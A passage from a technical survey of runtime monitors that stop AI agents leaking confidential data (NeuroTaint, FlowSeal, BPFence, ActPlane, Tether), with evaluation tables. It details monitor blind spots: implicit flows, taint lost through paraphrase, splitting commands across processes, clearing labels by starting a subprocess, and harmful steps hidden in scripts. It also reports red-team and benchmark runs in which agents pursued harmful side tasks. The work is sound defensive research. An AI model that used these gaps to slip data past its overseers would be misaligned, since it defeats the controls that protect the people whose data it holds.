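If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint prompts a language model with a counterfactual question. The model receives the original history and a copy in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source's content. It then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow. The answer is only a prediction, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate.

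In the merger example, the four text comparisons should find nothing, because "build passed" doesn't resemble anything in the file. The counterfactual question may catch the flow, but perhaps in only one of the two cases. Suppose the agent posts "build passed" if the file confirms the merger and "build failed" otherwise. With neutral text in place of the file, it would post "build failed". NeuroTaint can therefore report the flow when the merger is on, because the message changes. If the merger is off, the message stays the same and NeuroTaint misses the flow, even though the channel's readers learn that the merger is off. A better test would substitute the opposite answer, but the auditor would need to know the possible answers.

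Even a correct report comes too late to stop the post. The policy author would also have to add the file to NeuroTaint's sources, because the sample policy lists only places where an attacker might write.

The same limit applies to TaintBench, the benchmark built to evaluate NeuroTaint. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from an attacker-controlled source is meant to reach or influence a sink. The benchmark therefore measures the spread of attackers' content, not the theft of secrets. The table compares NeuroTaint with a FIDES-style baseline, which treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. Precision is the share of reports that were correct, recall is the share of real flows found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last row was calculated with simple arithmetic.

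| Detector | False alarms (of 200) | Missed flows (of 200) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 106 | 92 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Reporting every scenario | 200 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

NeuroTaint did well, but the baseline is weak. The baseline scored lower than a detector that reports every scenario, and 40 of its 92 misses came from four frameworks on which it reported nothing. It also leaves out the main feature of FIDES, hiding content and blocking calls during the run. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that tests only whether the agent did something unsafe, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

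NeuroTaint caught 37 of the 40 scenarios that needed the counterfactual question. This is encouraging evidence that it can detect attackers who steer an agent's choice of tool, but the scenarios don't test whether a secret can steer the agent's choice of words. Most false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or contained facts the model had already learned.

These results are for agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, but that figure is hard to interpret because TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen. If a stronger model ignores the attacker's text and nothing spreads, the scenario still counts as a missed flow.

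An audit averages about a quarter of a second per run. It can't replace checking messages before they are sent, but a policy author could use it on old traces to estimate how often session-wide taint would have blocked messages that showed no sign of the private data.

### Memory and other agents

Many agents keep notes between sessions. The monitor can label these notes the way it labels files, so that a secret saved in one session is still labeled private when a later session reads it.

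NeuroTaint stores the label next to each note and saves its graph when the session ends. When a later session retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the link to the original source. It still did worst on TaintBench with Mem0, a memory system for agents, where it missed three of ten flows. After repeated paraphrasing and delayed retrieval, the text can resemble the source too little for NeuroTaint's text comparisons to detect the match, even when the graph has the right link.

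A monitor that relies on labels alone doesn't lose taint this way, but it spreads taint too widely. If the application loads the whole memory at the start of each session, one private note taints every future session. Labels on individual notes help only if the application loads just the notes it needs.

Taint can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. In Wu and Gong's main example, an engineering agent writes an internal log entry about a bug fix in Titan. A marketing agent, told to keep customers informed, emails all of them about the fix. Neither agent breaks its own department's rules, and the marketing agent cannot tell that the name Titan is confidential.

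In Wu and Gong's solution, a small program runs alongside each agent and attaches a signed token to every outgoing message. The token identifies the source of the information and carries its labels and restrictions, such as "not for external audiences". When the receiving agent tries to act, its program can check with the source's program whether the action is allowed. The reply is only yes or no, so the engineering department doesn't have to share its records. The labels survive paraphrasing because they are tied to the source rather than the wording. However, they depend on the source's program detecting that a message concerns Titan, and on the company having recorded the restriction in its data.

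The system reached an F1 score of 0.95 on its developers' own benchmark of 200 scenarios, but only 0.53 when the tokens weren't passed on, which is good evidence that the tokens matter within this design. The 0.95 is less impressive, because 160 of the scenarios are violations and flagging all 200 as violations would score 0.89. FORGE's dependency graph also carries labels between agents, but it needs a shared record of their messages, whereas the tokens let departments keep their records separate.

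### Letting a second model judge the message

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that combines session-wide taint with a judgement about each message. It is designed for personal assistants that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who try to extract those records through ordinary requests. Code outside the agent's model intercepts every tool call and keeps a list of the private records that the agent has read. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both.

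When the agent writes to someone who isn't on a trusted list, FlowSeal sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". That model never receives the conversation, so an outsider can't use it to pass off a disclosure as routine work. Unlike Rule A, this check can let a harmless message go out even after the agent has read something private.

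FlowSeal also covers some implicit flows. An agent can disclose a fact through what it leaves unchanged, for instance by correcting only the false entries in a document from an outsider. Every edit to a shared document is a tool call, so the second model can compare the result with the private records. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the rate of this kind of disclosure was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal.

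Across all the simulated attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the earlier defences. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their threat model and did not test FIDES. They say that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe code that checks the policy before each tool runs.

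FlowSeal's confidentiality proof doesn't cover cases where the second model wrongly answers "safe". The merger example would probably be one of them, because the second model would receive the merger file and the words "build passed" but not the conversation that connects them. FlowSeal withholds the conversation so that outsiders can't use it to manipulate the judgement.

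## Running the automaton on system calls in the kernel

When an agent runs a script through its shell tool, a monitor at the tool-call boundary may record only the script's name. The script could open a confidential file, compress it and upload it without making another tool call.

Each step involves a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program cannot open a file, start another program or connect to a network without making one. The requests are the same whether the agent typed a command, put it in a script or ran a compiled program. A monitor inside the kernel can therefore run the automaton on events like "process 4121 opened forecast.csv" and "process 4121 connected to 203.0.113.5".

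Developers already write rules that need such events. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. The files contained 1,361 rules, and 45% concerned commands, file accesses or network connections that a kernel monitor could check. Only 16% depended on earlier events, but 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. One example is Rule A with a single source: data from .env, a file that usually holds passwords and access keys, must not reach the network.

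### Small programs inside the kernel

eBPF is a Linux feature for adding small programs to a running kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, describes how it works. The kernel first passes each program to a verifier, which rejects any program that might loop forever or access memory outside its bounds. This keeps a faulty program from crashing the machine, but it also means that a policy has to compile to short code with a fixed amount of memory. The kernel then translates the program into machine code and runs it whenever execution reaches a chosen point, called a hook. Programs keep their state in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several programs can share.

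The choice of hook determines whether the program can block an operation or only observe it. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks come just before a sensitive operation, and if the program returns an error, the kernel doesn't carry out the operation. Tracepoints come after the event, so a program there can only report it. Kprobes can go almost anywhere in the kernel, but a program attached to one can also only observe.

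A monitor outside the kernel could check the same operations, but the computer would have to switch to it and back for every event. A program could also evade the monitor by passing the check with a harmless file and swapping in another before the kernel opens it. A check at an LSM hook avoids this race because it examines the arguments that the kernel is about to use.

### From a BPFence policy to a monitor

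Galletta's BPFence, published in September 2026, compiles policies about sequences of events into eBPF programs. He designed it for servers where many customers share one kernel, and the paper doesn't discuss AI agents.

His main example is an attacker who has broken into one computer and uses it to reach another. The attacker reads a private key for SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers), connects to port 22 on another machine, where SSH normally listens, and then executes a command. Plenty of ordinary programs do each of these things. The policy defines two conditions with the keyword "happened", which is the "once" operator of temporal logic:

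- *key_read* becomes true when the process reads a file in a user's or the administrator's SSH folder.
- *ssh_connected* becomes true when the process connects to port 22 and *key_read* is already true.

A final clause forbids the process to execute anything when *ssh_connected* is true, and the policy's action is to kill the process.

| Event | key_read | ssh_connected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
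| Start | false | false | |
| Read /home/alice/.ssh/id_rsa | true | false | Allow |
| Connect to 10.0.0.7, port 22 | true | true | Allow |
| Execute a command | true | true | Kill |

If the process connects first and reads the key afterwards, *ssh_connected* stays false and the command runs.

Each clause tests events with predicates such as "a read of a file in this folder". A predicate can be true, false or not applicable. The third value matters when a rule contains "not". For example, to keep a process away from other folders, a policy might forbid any event that is "not a read in /public". With only two values, every network connection would break this rule, since a connection is not a read in /public. In BPFence the predicate doesn't apply to connections, so the rule ignores them.

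The compiler turns the policy into a temporal formula like the one for Rule A:

G ¬(O(O key read ∧ connection to port 22) ∧ execute)

It then builds a small automaton for each clause and runs these automata side by side. Each "happened" condition uses one bit, which never returns to 0 once set, and each "forbid" clause uses one bit to record whether it has been violated. The SSH policy needs three bits for each process it monitors.

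An eBPF program runs at only one hook, so BPFence generates three programs here, for reads, connections and executions, which share one map. The read program sets the first bit, the connection program sets the second if the first is set, and the execution program kills the process if the second is set. The number of clauses is known in advance, so the compiler writes out the code for each one. The generated code therefore has no loops, which satisfies the verifier.

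### A rule against exfiltration

The SSH policy lets the connection through, and data could leave over it. A rule against exfiltration has to act one step earlier. This illustration uses BPFence's syntax:

```
let secret_read = happened(
  read("/work/confidential/forecast.csv")
)

policy no_exfiltration {
  apply to pid action deny
  forbid connect(_, _) when secret_read
}
```

The underscores stand for any address and any port, and "apply to pid" gives every process its own history. When a process opens forecast.csv, the program at the file hook sets the bit for that process, which records the state of Rule A's two-state automaton. When the same process tries to connect to anything, the program at the connection hook finds the bit set and returns an error, so the kernel never opens the connection.

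Several details could defeat it:

- **Other names for the file.** An agent could give the file a second name through a link and open that instead. For literal paths, BPFence follows the identity of the file rather than its name, so links and renames don't help. A copy is a new file, however.
- **Folders.** A pattern such as /work/confidential/* matches only one directory level, so it misses files in subfolders.
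- **Open connections.** A process that connected before it read the file can send the data over the existing connection, and some protocols send data without connecting at all. The policy should also forbid sends.
- **The agent's own connection.** If the application around the model reads the file itself, the rule stops it from opening a new connection to the model's provider, and the agent stops working. The policy then needs an exception for the provider's address, which assumes that the provider may receive the file.

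### Events that the kernel can only observe

A policy author can easily write a rule that the kernel cannot enforce. BPFence's type checker catches this by classifying policies by what can trigger a violation: an event at an LSM hook, an event the kernel can only observe, or a missed deadline. Policies of the first type may deny an operation or kill a process, while the others may only raise an alert.

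BPFence's standard library observes process creation through a tracepoint on the "clone" system call. The new process already exists when the eBPF program runs, so the compiler rejects any policy that tries to deny its creation. Clone is the only one of the library's 14 events that the kernel can't deny, so policies can block all the usual sources and sinks for exfiltration. A rule that a process must close every file within five seconds of opening it can also only raise an alert, because a monitor can't stop time from passing.

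The checker is stricter than it needs to be. It gives a rule the type of the forbidden event or of the earlier event the rule depends on, whichever is weaker. It therefore rejects a rule that denies a connection after a clone, even though the monitor only has to remember the clone and could still deny the connection. The checker excludes some useful rules this way, but it never accepts an unenforceable one.

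### The proof, the case studies and the overhead

Galletta proves that the automaton is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the automaton reports a violation after a trace, the trace violates the policy's formula. Completeness means that if a trace violates the formula, the automaton reports this by the end of the trace, provided that the monitor receives every relevant event and at least one event arrives after each missed deadline. Rule A has no deadlines, so completeness for this rule requires only that the monitor receive every relevant event.

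The proofs are on paper and cover the automaton, not the eBPF code. Users have to trust the compiler, the loader and the kernel. The monitor must also be in place before the process starts. Its updates to shared memory must be atomic because programs on several processor cores may change the same bit at once.

Galletta describes soundness as "no false positives", meaning that the automaton reports only violations of the formula. A process that reads the forecast and then connects to a server for a software update violates the formula, so the automaton correctly reports it, but the user would still call the report a false alarm.

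He tested BPFence on seven attack patterns:

| Case | Behaviour that the policy catches | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised server | A server starts a shell, which then runs programs, connects to the network or writes configuration files | Kill |
| Resource exhaustion | A process clones itself over 100 times in a second or opens over 50 connections in ten seconds | Alert |
| Container isolation | Data flows from a more sensitive container to a less sensitive one through the file system | Deny |
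| Data exfiltration | A process reads a sensitive file and then opens a connection | Deny |
| SSH attack | A process reads a key, connects and executes a command | Kill |
| Persistence | After starting a shell, a process schedules jobs or edits the list of user accounts | Kill |
| File integrity | An unauthorised program writes to a protected file | Deny |

For each case, he ran one program that imitated the attack and a similar but legitimate one. BPFence responded correctly to all 14. This shows that the compiled monitors work as intended, but it provides very little evidence about false alarms in daily use, because he tested each policy on only one harmless program, chosen to fit it.

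The overhead is modest. In a program that repeatedly opened and closed files, each operation took 1,318 nanoseconds at baseline. A policy with one clause added 240 nanoseconds (18.2%), and one with 20 clauses added 295. Each additional "happened" condition added about 19 nanoseconds. Most of the fixed overhead came from working out the file's path. On nginx, a web server, a policy combining two of the case studies reduced throughput by 5.5%. An agent would probably slow down less because it spends much of its time waiting for the model.

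### When every command is a new process

BPFence assumes that attackers don't deliberately evade its policies, for instance by splitting an attack across processes. But an agent splits its actions across processes even when it isn't trying to evade a policy, because each shell command it runs normally starts at least one new process, which exits when the command finishes.

Suppose an agent prints forecast.csv with one command and uploads the text with another. The first process has the bit set but makes no connection, and the second makes a connection but has never opened the file. The rule above allows both because it keeps a separate history for each process.

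BPFence partly remedies this by copying a process's history to any child process it starts. This catches a Python script that opens the file and then launches an upload program. It doesn't help with the two separate commands, because history passes only from parent to child, and the process that printed the file is not the parent of the one that uploads the text. Galletta leaves attacks by cooperating processes to future work and suggests grouping processes by cause and effect instead of by a fixed scope.

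A policy author can already widen the rule's scope by replacing "pid" with "cgroup", which makes all processes in a control group share one history. The kernel uses control groups to manage sets of processes together, and container software typically puts each container in its own group. If the agent runs its commands in one container, printing the forecast sets the bit for the whole container, and the kernel then denies the upload.

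This is the better setting for an agent, but it over-taints in the same way as a session-wide label. After any process reads confidential data, no process in the container can connect to anything, including a package server. The bit never resets while the container exists, so the user has to start a new container without the confidential data. Two agents in the same container would also taint each other. The policy author can reduce the disruption by exempting the servers the agent needs, as long as nobody outside the company can read what the agent sends there.

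A kernel monitor scoped to a container also receives no events from outside it. The printed text goes back to the model, which might then call an email tool that runs on another machine, so a monitor on the tool calls has to detect that send.

### Labels on processes and files

Zheng and colleagues released ActPlane in June 2026 for agent harnesses, their term for the software around the model. It also uses eBPF, but it attaches labels to individual processes, files and network endpoints. A version of the rule in ActPlane's language might look like this (an illustration based on its published grammar):

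```
source SECRET = file "/work/confidential/**"

rule no-exfiltration:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Confidential data must stay on this machine."
```

The first line defines a label and specifies which objects receive it. The rule specifies an effect, an operation and the label that triggers it. When the rule fires, the harness passes the reason to the model. Of the three effects, "block" denies the operation at an LSM hook, "kill" terminates the process after the operation, and "notify" only informs the agent. Preventing exfiltration requires "block", because the data may already have been sent by the time "kill" terminates the process.

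A process that reads a labelled file takes on the file's labels, a file takes on the labels of any process that writes to it, and a new process inherits its parent's labels. A copy of forecast.csv therefore carries the label SECRET, and the kernel blocks any process that reads the copy and then tries to connect. The kernel stores each object's labels in 64 bits, one bit per label, so it can combine two sets with a single operation.

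Rules can also include an exception that expires. One of the paper's example rules kills any attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit to a source file. BPFence's "happened" conditions can't express this kind of expiry because they never reset. An approval that lapses when the agent reads new private data has the same structure.

The next table applies the published rules to four runs. Neither paper tested these runs.

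| Run | BPFence, per process | BPFence, per container | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program opens the file and connects | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| A program opens the file and starts another, which connects | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| One command copies the file, and a later one uploads the copy | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| One command prints the file, and a later one sends text written by the model | Allowed | Denied | Depends on the printed text |

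In the last run, the text travels from the first command to the harness, usually through a pipe (a channel between two processes), and then to the model. The ActPlane paper doesn't specify whether labels follow the text. If they do, the harness becomes SECRET, every command it starts afterwards inherits the label, and ActPlane behaves much like a container-wide rule. If they don't, the model can put the forecast into its next command and send it out. The kernel can't apply a rule between these two because it can't determine what the model took from the text. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android-based agent system that avoids part of the problem by replacing private values with placeholders before the model receives them.

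One statement in the ActPlane paper needs checking before anyone relies on the labels for confidentiality. Because labels only accumulate, Zheng and colleagues suggest dealing with over-tainting by starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. But they also say that labels spread when one process starts another. If an agent could clear SECRET this way, it could easily evade the rule above. The suggestion may apply only to labels from the agent's own rules, since they say an agent can't declassify labels set by a higher authority.

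That distinction comes from ActPlane's policy domains. A trusted program loads the main policy before the agent starts, and the agent can't change it. The agent may add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but a check inside the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule. Zheng and colleagues want agents to write rules because 74% of the rules that could be checked from system activity or file contents left out details specific to the project or task, such as which command runs the tests. They consider these added rules an aid to a well-meaning agent, not a security guarantee. A rule against exfiltration therefore belongs in the main policy.

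### ActPlane's evaluation

Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent translate 607 rules from the projects' instruction files. All compiled, two after a second attempt, at an average cost of $0.028. They then selected 38 rules and generated five runs for each, two that complied with the rule and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one used a script, and one hid the forbidden step behind a harmless-looking command. A language model judged the outcomes.

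| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as a filter | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The three systems that work on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. This is good evidence that kernel events show actions that don't appear in tool calls.

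"Corrected" means that the agent learned of the violation and could try to comply, which is a different goal from stopping a leak. Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, compared with 77.2% with them, but the agent often didn't understand what it had done wrong. The single false alarm in that row is misleading because the judge counted any warning about a compliant action as a false alarm, and this version gave the agent no explanation that the judge could count. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms in the full version.

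The translating agent then revised the rules for the 28 missed violations, and detection rose to 94.7%. Zheng and colleagues reran only those 28 runs, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules caused more false alarms. Few of the original rules were about exfiltration, since network operations made up less than 1% of the hooks in the translated set.

A second test, on OpenAgentSafety, is closer to data exfiltration. It has 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that include an unsafe request, such as to send out credentials or wipe a system's configuration. Without enforcement, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote a policy for each task after reading the task's description. This is easier than writing a policy against prompt injection, where the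 harmful request is hidden in content that nobody has read when the policy is written.

With 32 rules loaded and none firing, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%.

ActPlane missed 28 unsafe actions. In some, the harm was in a chat message, and in others it was in the content of a file, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In the rest, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a service in another container. The policy had a rule for the sink in these cases, but the kernel hooks didn't cover the route the agent took to reach it.

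## Judging a command by its effects, compared with judging the call

A call-level monitor judges an action by the tool's name, its arguments and the result it returns, while an effect-level monitor judges it by what it does to files, processes and the network. BPFence and ActPlane work at the effect level, and their blocking rules check each operation just before the kernel carries it out. *Tether* describes another effect-level monitor, which runs the whole shell command in a disposable sandbox and keeps the results only if the policy allows everything the command did.

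### From a command to a verdict

Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox, where file changes go to a temporary layer and outgoing requests go to a local proxy.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls.
3. A component named Isolate translates the system calls and the proxy's records into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that host".
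4. The policy engine checks each abstract action against the rules and the current labels.
5. If the engine allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The temporary layer builds on try, a tool described in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The tool stacks a writable directory on top of the real one. If a program changes a file, the changed copy goes into the top directory, and if it deletes a file, a marker there hides the original. The program reads files it hasn't changed from the real directory underneath. A person using try can review the list of changes and choose which to apply, whereas Tether applies changes according to the policy.

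Network requests can't wait until the command has finished, because most programs need the server's reply before they can continue. The proxy therefore holds each request while the policy engine checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. Tether can't take back a request it has forwarded, so if a command uploads a public report and then makes a forbidden change to a file, Tether can undo the change but not the upload.

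Lamprou and colleagues built `try` to contain accidents and everyday mistakes, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs that attempt to evade it. Tether relies on the temporary layer even though it assumes that an attacker may control every command the agent runs. Its users therefore have to trust the layer to contain attacks that `try` was not designed to stop.

To infer the abstract actions, Isolate works out which process started which and keeps a list of the files each process has read. A process that receives another's output also receives its list. When a process writes to a file, Isolate infers a plain write if the list is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a concatenation if it contains several. When a process sends something to the network, Isolate infers an upload of every file on the list. Printed output goes back to the model, so if a process prints anything, Isolate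 infers that the model has read every file on the list.

System calls don't show which of the bytes a program read ended up in its output. A script that reads a.txt and then writes b.txt counts as copying a.txt, even if the text it writes is unrelated to a.txt. Isolate over-taints in this way so that it doesn't miss a real copy.

### The same upload, allowed once and denied once

The main example in *Tether* concerns a company's server inventory, data/servers.csv. The user wants the agent to check the inventory locally and to upload harmless status reports to api.github.com, but the inventory itself must not leave. The agent proposes three commands:

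1. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com.
2. Copy data/servers.csv over scratch/report.txt.
3. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com, using exactly the same command as in step 1.

The upload rule, in a simplified form, is:

```
on upload(file, host):
  if label(file) is at most Public, allow
  otherwise deny
```

The two files have these labels after each step:

| Step | Inferred action | Inventory | Report | Verdict |
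|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Sensitive | Public | |
| 1 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory to the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |

The third command is identical to the first, so a check on the command alone, such as an allowlist, has to allow both or deny both. The Tether team wrote an allowlist for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. It lets the agent read the data folder, write to the scratch folder and send requests to GitHub. It allows all three steps because it doesn't connect the body of the second upload with the inventory.

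A history rule can deny step 3. The team's version in Dogwood forbids uploading any file that an earlier call copied from the inventory, unless the agent has rewritten the file since. This rule works if the agent copies files with a dedicated tool that names the source and the destination. If the agent uses a general shell tool, the history contains only the text of each command, and the rule has to match the copying command word for word.

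The methods differ more clearly in two further runs. In one, the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report. In the other, the agent has read the inventory but uploads a status page that it copied from a public template.

| Upload | Allowlist | History rule for one copy | Broad history rule | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, before any copying | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
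| Report, after a direct copy of the inventory | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Report, after a copy through a temporary file | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Status page copied from a public template | Allow | Allow | Deny | Allow |

The broad history rule forbids uploading any file that the agent wrote after reading the inventory, including the harmless status page. To allow that page, a policy author could instead write a pattern for each possible chain of copies. With m tools that can copy data, a chain of j copies can take m^j forms, so three tools and chains of up to four copies require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. Tether needs only the one upload rule because labels carry over to each copy.

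Strands Box, the AWS sandbox that works with Dogwood, is an intermediate case. Its shell records which files each command reads and writes, so a rule can treat "one command read the inventory and wrote the report" as a copy. But the shell records this only for commands it implements, and longer chains still need longer rules. The verdicts for OpenShell and Dogwood are based on their designs, not on tests.

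### The security state and three of its rules

Tether's policy engine keeps a state with three parts, S = (T, P, σ):

- **T, the context taint,** is the label of everything the model has taken into its conversation. It starts at the lowest label.
- **P, the privilege level,** records whether the agent is acting as an ordinary user or as an administrator.
- **σ, the label map,** gives a label to each file and network host. It has separate entries for attributes such as content, location and size, so a file's size can be public while its content is secret.

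In the benchmark policy, each label has a confidentiality part (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity part (Trusted or Untrusted). The operator ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value of each part.

Eleven abstract actions can update this state or trigger a rule. These three updates do most of the work of following data:

| Action | Typical cause | Update |
|---|---|---|
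| read(f) | A program reads f and prints something | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| copy(f, g) | A program that has read only f overwrites g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ the label of g's folder |
| write(g) | A program that has read no files writes to g | σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T |

In step 2 of the example, the report's new label is Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive. A copy replaces the old label. A write can raise the label but not lower it, so a sensitive file stays sensitive after the agent types a harmless sentence into it.

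The update for read limits what the example can show. Suppose the agent runs a script that checks the inventory and prints "42 servers, no errors". The script has read the inventory and printed something, so T becomes Sensitive. The simplified upload rule ignores T, but the fuller rules in *Tether* combine T with the file's label, so they would then deny every upload to GitHub, including the harmless status report the user wanted. The fuller rules need T because the model can add text from its conversation to a request that also carries a public file.

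No action lowers T, so after that one script, Tether treats uploads to outside hosts much as Rule A does for the rest of the run. The precision in the example therefore depends on the agent moving the inventory around without receiving output from any program that has read it, but coding agents usually read the files they work on. Tether omits declassification because its benchmark policy didn't need it, and the paper says it would be easy to add. An agent that must both check confidential files and publish reports would almost certainly need declassification.

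Judging a command by its effects also depends on the starting labels, which the policy author assigns with patterns such as "any path that ends in id_rsa is Secret". In the benchmark policy, a file or host that matches no pattern starts as public and trusted, so a confidential spreadsheet in an unlisted folder has no protection.

### What the Lean proofs cover

The team wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also state theorems and check their proofs. The proofs are about the same code that evaluates a policy during a run, so nobody has to show separately that the code matches the definition used in the proofs.

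Some of the theorems hold for every policy in the language. Adding a more permissive rule can't undo a denial by an existing one. If a policy requires another policy, it can't allow anything that the required policy denies. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

The team also proved seven properties of the 24-rule benchmark policy, for every starting state and for runs of any length. Under the exfiltration property, data that starts out Secret can reach only local hosts, and data that starts out Sensitive can reach only local hosts and the task's own services, such as its database. The theorem defines "reach" by following the data itself through the abstract actions. A theorem showing only that the monitor never lets a Sensitive label out would be much weaker, because a label can be wrong.

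The theorem does not cover Internal data, which the benchmark policy allows the agent to send to any host the task permits. A company that wants to keep its internal documents inside would have to tighten the rule and prove the stronger property.

A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean rejects any proof with a wrong step, which reduces the risk of relying on the model. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the property, which the policy author can use to find the faulty rule.

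All these proofs start from the abstract actions. If Isolate fails to report a copy, the label map still lists the new file as public and the engine allows its upload, yet every theorem remains true. The parts of the system therefore have very different kinds of support:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Label updates and evaluation of rules | Lean proofs |
| Seven properties of the benchmark policy | Lean proofs |
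| Translation of system calls into abstract actions | Testing |
| Kernel, tracer, temporary layer, proxy, Lean's own software | Trust |
| Starting labels and lists of permitted hosts | The policy author's judgement |

The team tested Isolate with randomly generated file operations whose correct labels it knew in advance. A test program carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and the team compared the resulting labels and verdict with the correct ones. The team also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to steal files or tamper with protected ones in ten tasks. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version of Tether and in none against the third version. The team had fixed the faults the attacks revealed in each round, so the last result shows that the fixes worked but is weaker evidence about faults this model didn't find. A second model also discarded any action outside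 Tether's scope before it reached Tether.

### Results on recorded runs

For the main evaluation, the team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has over 340 software engineering tasks in ten environments that imitate production systems. The agent worked only on its main task in harmless runs and also pursued a harmful side task in attack runs.

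The team compared Tether with Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto Mode uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to review each proposed action. The team tested Auto Mode both with its default instructions alone and with Tether's policy text added.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
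| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
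| | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The results differed between the benchmarks, which the totals don't show. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was clearly better on both measures. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but raised only a third as many false alarms as Tether. A company that could tolerate a rare miss might prefer Auto Mode with the policy for that kind of work. However, Auto Mode's verdict on the same run can change from one attempt to the next, and neither of its configurations detected attacks whose harmful step was inside a script.

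These figures cover only runs that Tether could trace. The team excluded runs that it couldn't replay or that involved background processes, databases or other activity Tether doesn't model. It also excluded runs where the harm lay in the meaning of a permitted change, because detecting it requires a judgement about content. These made up 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. No label rule can catch them, but a language model such as the one in Auto Mode might, so excluding them favours Tether in the comparison.

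Background processes and databases account for a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. Tether can detect when an agent starts a background process or contacts a database, and a stricter policy can block that step. But the stricter policy would also interrupt harmless runs, such as those where a developer's agent starts a test server or queries a database for good reason. The 4.7% false-positive rate doesn't include these runs.

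The policy also had an advantage because the team tuned it on benchmark traces. The team asked a language model to propose rules, tried them on the traces, looked for rules that blocked harmless work, and repeated this until the policy no longer blocked too much and still satisfied the seven properties. *Tether* reports no test on runs that weren't used in this process. The team also used each task's description, but not the harmful side tasks, to set its labels and permitted hosts. A company adopting the system would start with a policy that hadn't been fitted to its agents' work, so it should expect more false alarms at first and perhaps some missed attacks.

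The replay method also can't show how an agent would react to a denial, and a real agent might look for another way to finish its task. The policy protects system files and administrator rights as well as confidential data, so the 344 blocked attacks can't all be counted as prevented leaks.

Despite these reservations, the result is good evidence for the basic idea. One set of rules, with labels adjusted to each task, could separate harmful from harmless shell work in several hundred varied tasks, as long as the tracer could follow what the commands did.

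### When a search reads everything

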